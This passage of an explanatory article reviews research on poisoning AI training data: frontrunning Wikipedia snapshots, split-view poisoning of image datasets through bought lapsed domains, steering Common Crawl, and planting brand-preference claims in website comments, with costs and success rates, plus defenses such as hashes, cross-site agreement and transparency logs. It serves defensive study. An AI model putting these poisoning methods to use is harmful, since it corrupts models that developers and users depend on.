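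Offline editions of Wikipedia are a closer parallel to a training set, since their makers also had to choose one fixed version of each article. WikiTrust, developed at the University of California, Santa Cruz, scored each word by how well it had survived revision by editors with a good record. Erik Möller of the Wikimedia Foundation told The Signpost (2009) that it might identify the "best recent revision" of an article for such exports. Wikipedia's Version 1.0 Editorial Team later used code based on WikiTrust to choose revisions for an offline collection, Version 0.8. The team describes the result as apparently "largely vandalism-free", but gives no measured error rate. WikiTrust's server has since gone offline, though the team has said it plans to revive this method.

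### Bad edits that outlast the hold

Most quick reverts come from bots and volunteers who watch the list of recent changes. An edit that gets past them is found mainly when an editor happens to read the page, which can take days and sometimes years. A longer hold therefore helps least on articles with few readers and in languages with few moderators, especially if there are many articles per volunteer. On Swedish Wikipedia, 68% of the revisions made in October 2024 were still unreviewed when Wikimedia's researchers examined them the following year, although most looked low-risk.

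Changes that look valid are even harder to catch. Carlini and colleagues warn that an attacker could make small edits over time that affect a model but give a human reviewer no reason to object. Nobody has measured how long such edits would last, but honest mistakes provide a rough comparison. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025) tracked citations of retracted scientific papers, a problem readers can't see without looking up the paper. The median time to correction was 3.68 years overall and about seven and a half years for the life sciences. A curator who wanted to catch half of these errors by waiting would have to hold the snapshot for more than three years.

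## The paper's other mitigations: hashes, agreement between sites and public logs

Random timing and review both need a curator who copies the pages and decides when to publish them. Many image datasets have no central copy. Their maintainers publish an index, a list of web addresses with a caption for each image, and every user downloads the images from the original sites. The images listed in LAION-5B, an index with five billion entries, would fill several hundred terabytes, which makes them hard to distribute. Copyright and privacy rules also discourage maintainers from sharing the files.

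Such datasets are open to split-view poisoning, in which an attacker changes what a listed address serves after the maintainers saw it and before users download it. The simplest way to do this is to buy a domain that its owner has let lapse. Carlini and colleagues checked every domain in ten image datasets to see which were for sale. At July 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images, for $60 a year. Even a new dataset can contain lapsed domains. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of its images for under $1,000.

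Attackers can poison a model even though they can't alter the captions. On a private copy of LAION-400M, the researchers took 1,000 images whose captions contained a chosen word, such as "apple", and replaced them all with one unrelated picture. They did this for ten words and trained an image-recognition model on the result. The model gave the picture the attacker's label in 60% of cases. The researchers also bought a few lapsed domains from each dataset and counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They looked for signs that someone had already used the attack and found none.

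### Checking each image against a hash

The remedy is to record what each image was when the maintainer first saw it:

1. The maintainer collects an image and computes the file's SHA-256 hash, which changes if any part of the file changes.
2. The maintainer publishes the hash in the index, next to the address and the caption.
3. The user's download program fetches the image and computes the hash of the file it received, before resizing or converting it.
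4. The program keeps the image if the two hashes match and discards it if they differ.

Someone who buys the domain later can still serve a different picture, but the program will discard it. To get around the check, the attacker would have to make a different file with the same SHA-256 hash, which cryptographers widely believed was impractical when Carlini and colleagues wrote the paper.

The maintainer has to compute the hash at the time of collection. A hash added years later matches whatever the address served by then, which could already be poisoned. Nobody saved the original files of LAION-400M, so the hashes now available for it presumably come from a later download. The hash must also cover the image itself. One release of LAION-5B included hashes of each address and caption, which stay the same when someone swaps the picture.

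Before the researchers contacted the maintainers, only PubFig and FaceScrub, two older collections of celebrity faces, came with cryptographic hashes of the images. Few people used them. Of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset, only one could check the hashes. Six datasets have since added SHA-256 hashes: Conceptual Captions 3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers also added optional hash checking to img2dataset, the download tool that made about three quarters of the requests to the domains they had bought.

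By default, *img2dataset* does not check images against published hashes. According to its documentation on PyPI, it computes and stores a SHA-256 hash of every image, but compares it with the published one only if the user names the column that holds the published hashes. The example command in the documentation uses MD5, an older and weaker hash function, so anyone with SHA-256 hashes has to change the settings. It is easy to make two files with the same MD5 hash, so a person who supplied the original image could have prepared a poisoned version with the same hash in advance, although someone who only bought the domain later could not.

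As the paper's reviewers objected, split-view poisoning works only where standard integrity checks are missing, but Carlini and colleagues found them missing almost everywhere. MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC, all released in 2023 after the paper first appeared, also came without hashes. The survey includes no later datasets. A user can judge a newer one by checking whether its index includes image hashes and whether whoever downloaded the copy turned on hash checking.

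### The cost of discarding changed images

Websites often resize, crop or re-encode their pictures, and each of these changes the hash. Carlini and colleagues still had the original files of Conceptual Captions 3M from 2018, so they could measure the effect. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Rejecting every image whose hash had changed would have thrown away 62% of the images that users could still download.

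Discarding every changed image would remove many spoiled images from PubFig but mostly good ones from FaceScrub. In PubFig, 52% of the images that the researchers could still download had changed, and a face-recognition model trained on the unchanged images named the right person in only 47% of the changed ones. Some sites had replaced the image with a placeholder, and others had added a watermark across the face. In FaceScrub, 29% had changed, but the model still named the right person in 88% of those.

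A perceptual hash would keep more of the good images because it is designed to stay the same, or nearly the same, when an image changes only slightly. COYO-700M includes hashes of this kind. They can detect accidental changes, but an attacker can adjust the pixels of a poisoned image until its hash matches the original's. Researchers have done this against several perceptual hash functions.

Maintainers could recover some of the lost images by reviewing the ones that changed. *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from the US National Security Agency and other security agencies, recommends that curators periodically download their listed data again and remove or flag anything that has changed until they have reviewed it. If a site had only resized an image, the maintainer could publish a new hash for it. For billions of images, most of this review would have to be automatic, and an attacker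 could try to fool the reviewing software.

### Why a hash doesn't protect a Wikipedia dump

Wikimedia also publishes SHA-256 hashes. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* (2025), an engineer describes adding a file of hashes to each of the new exports. The export job creates this file only after it has successfully exported a wiki, so users can also use the file to confirm that the export is complete.

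These hashes show whether a downloaded file is the one Wikimedia published, so they can reveal a damaged download or a mirror site that has altered the text. They can't detect frontrunning, because the malicious edit is already in the file when the job computes the hash.

Timing defenses, in turn, don't work against split-view poisoning. They depend on editors removing the malicious content, but a domain's owner can serve a poisoned image for as long as they pay for the domain. A dataset that combines Wikipedia text with images from an index needs both kinds of protection.

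### Common Crawl and agreement between sites

Common Crawl is a roughly monthly copy of a large part of the web, and it supplies most of the text in many training corpora. It has no trusted original to hash and no editors to revert bad changes. The crawl of September and October 2022 covered 3.15 billion pages on 34 million registered domains. About 41% of the addresses had not appeared in any earlier crawl, so they had no older version to compare.

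In an appendix to an earlier version of their paper, Carlini and colleagues describe how an attacker could exploit this. The attacker buys a lapsed domain that Common Crawl has visited before and waits for the crawler to return. Links on the poisoned pages can then lead the crawler to as many new pages as the attacker wants to create. Searching ten years of crawl records for suitable domains cost the researchers 84 cents. The crawler seems to visit dead domains less often, so recently lapsed ones are more useful to an attacker.

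Poisoning a noticeable share of the whole Common Crawl would be impractical, but developers usually train on selected parts of it. A megabyte of text is about 2.5 billionths of the crawl. If that megabyte passed the filters of CC-100, a multilingual dataset built from the crawl, it would make up 0.0012% of the English portion or 9.1% of the portion in Oromo, a language of Ethiopia and Kenya.

For sources like this, the paper suggests accepting content only if it appears on many sites. For example, a builder might keep an image and its caption only when the same pair appears on a certain number of websites, so an attacker would have to control that many. *AI Data Security* repeats the advice and recommends that organizations avoid web-crawled data for now if they can't vet it.

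A rule that content must appear on several sites is hard to apply to text, because most useful pages exist in only one place and the builder would lose them. Requiring agreement about facts instead of wording would save more pages, but then a program has to work out what each page claims. Carlini and colleagues leave such methods to future work, since the right one depends on how a developer processes the data. One person can also buy many domains cheaply, so the builder would need to count independent owners, which domain records don't reliably show.

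### Public logs

Hash checks rely on the maintainer being honest and giving everyone the same index. An intruder who took over the maintainer's server could replace both the image addresses and the hashes, perhaps only for selected users. To guard against this, Carlini and colleagues propose public logs modeled on certificate transparency. That system keeps public, append-only lists of the certificates that identify websites to browsers, so site owners can spot certificates they never requested.

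A dataset log would hold the address, caption and hash of every item. Users could check their copy of the index against it, and outsiders could search it for wrong captions and expired domains. A curator such as Wikimedia could also log its snapshots to show that everyone received the same text. The paper proposes similar logs for the download programs, since a tampered program could add poisoned items or skip the checks.

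*Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), a study of attacks on models that classify sounds, proposes committing to a dataset with a Merkle tree. The maintainer hashes each item, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until a single hash remains. Changing any item changes that final hash, so two users can confirm that they have the same dataset by comparing one short value instead of billions of entries. The maintainer also signs the data digitally, which shows who published it.

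Logs and signatures make it harder to alter a dataset secretly, but they don't show whether its contents were sound to begin with. A Wikipedia dump containing a frontrun edit would enter the log like any other. If developers later learned that an article had been poisoned, the log would still help them find which versions of a dataset contained it.

### Malicious comments on ordinary websites

An attacker doesn't have to own a website to put text on it. Graf and colleagues studied comment sections, where a program can post the same message across thousands of sites. They estimated how much of this text would reach a training corpus by multiplying three probabilities:

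- **The page has comments.** They scanned 181,857 pages from a late 2025 Common Crawl release and found comment systems on 3.4%.
- **The comment survives text extraction.** They replaced real comments in saved pages with their own, about 38 words long on average, and ran a standard program that extracts the main text. It kept 71.9% of them.
- **The page survives filtering.** They applied the filters used for the Dolma 3 corpus. About 29% of pages passed the general rules, 40% of those passed the language filter and 47% of the rest passed the quality filter, which leaves 5.5%.

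The product is 0.13%. Graf and colleagues point out that this exceeds Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3 documents, which is 0.067%. The comparison is rough because the 0.13% is a share of crawled pages before filtering, while Wikipedia's figure is a share of the corpus. If the filters removed other pages at the same rate, comments could reach about 2.4% of the finished documents. But in a separate count in the paper, only 23% of pages with comments let people post without an account. Limiting the attack to those pages would reduce the estimate to 0.03% of crawled pages, or about 0.55% of finished documents.

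Both figures assume that the attacker comments on every suitable page, so it is more useful to estimate how many comments a given amount of poison requires. If an attacker posts only on pages with comment sections, each comment has about a 4% chance of entering the corpus, provided the crawler visits the page. Getting 250 comments in therefore takes about 6,300 attempts, two and a half times the number of Wikipedia edits needed against a one-day hold. But the comments have no deadline, and no single group of volunteers watches all the sites. The attacker may also need more comments than this, because the 250 poisoned documents in the earlier backdoor experiments each contained more poison than a 38-word comment.

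Graf and colleagues posted comments only on test copies of WordPress, the most common comment platform, to avoid harming real sites. All three automated methods they tried worked without logging in. They could not measure how many comments real spam filters would block. They also ruled out advertisements as a route. They found no text ads in more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl's saved pages, because browsers load ads only after the page.

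The researchers then trained models on corpora with planted claims that one brand was better than another, such as that Boeing was better than Airbus. They measured how often each model assigned a higher probability to a statement favoring the attacker's brand than to the same statement with the names swapped. The table shows the increase over a clean model, in percentage points, before and after instruction tuning.

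| Poisoned share of training tokens | 65 million parameters, before tuning | After tuning | 1.3 billion parameters, before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 3.0 | 1.8 | 11.2 | 2.3 |
| 0.01% | 9.5 | 5.5 | 18.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.1% | 18.6 | 7.4 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

The lower doses are more realistic, since a comment is only a small part of a page. Before tuning, the larger model learned much more from the smallest dose than the smaller model did. After tuning, its preference was only two or three points above normal at any dose, which is hard to distinguish from noise with 20 test statements per pair of brands. The claims were written as a chat between a user and an assistant, which a filter could easily recognize. When the researchers removed the labels to make the text look more like an ordinary comment, the effect in the larger tuned model disappeared. Comments can reach the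 training data, but these experiments give little evidence that they would change a finished assistant's preferences.

None of the defenses in Carlini and colleagues' paper deals well with this attack. A hash computed after the crawl covers the comment along with the rest of the page. Random timing doesn't help against text that stays up for months, and a hold works only on sites whose owners delete spam. Requiring agreement between sites could even help the attacker, who can post the same claim on enough sites to satisfy the rule.

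Graf and colleagues suggest that developers treat comments separately from the rest of the page, either removing them before extracting the text or filtering them more strictly. Removing all comments would be simplest but would lose useful discussions. Developers could also compare successive crawls and treat newly added comments as riskier, which would give site owners some time to delete spam, much as a hold does for Wikipedia's editors. Site owners could require accounts or limit how fast people post. WordPress runs on 85% of the pages with comments, so stricter defaults there would reach most of them. The researchers did not test any of these measures.
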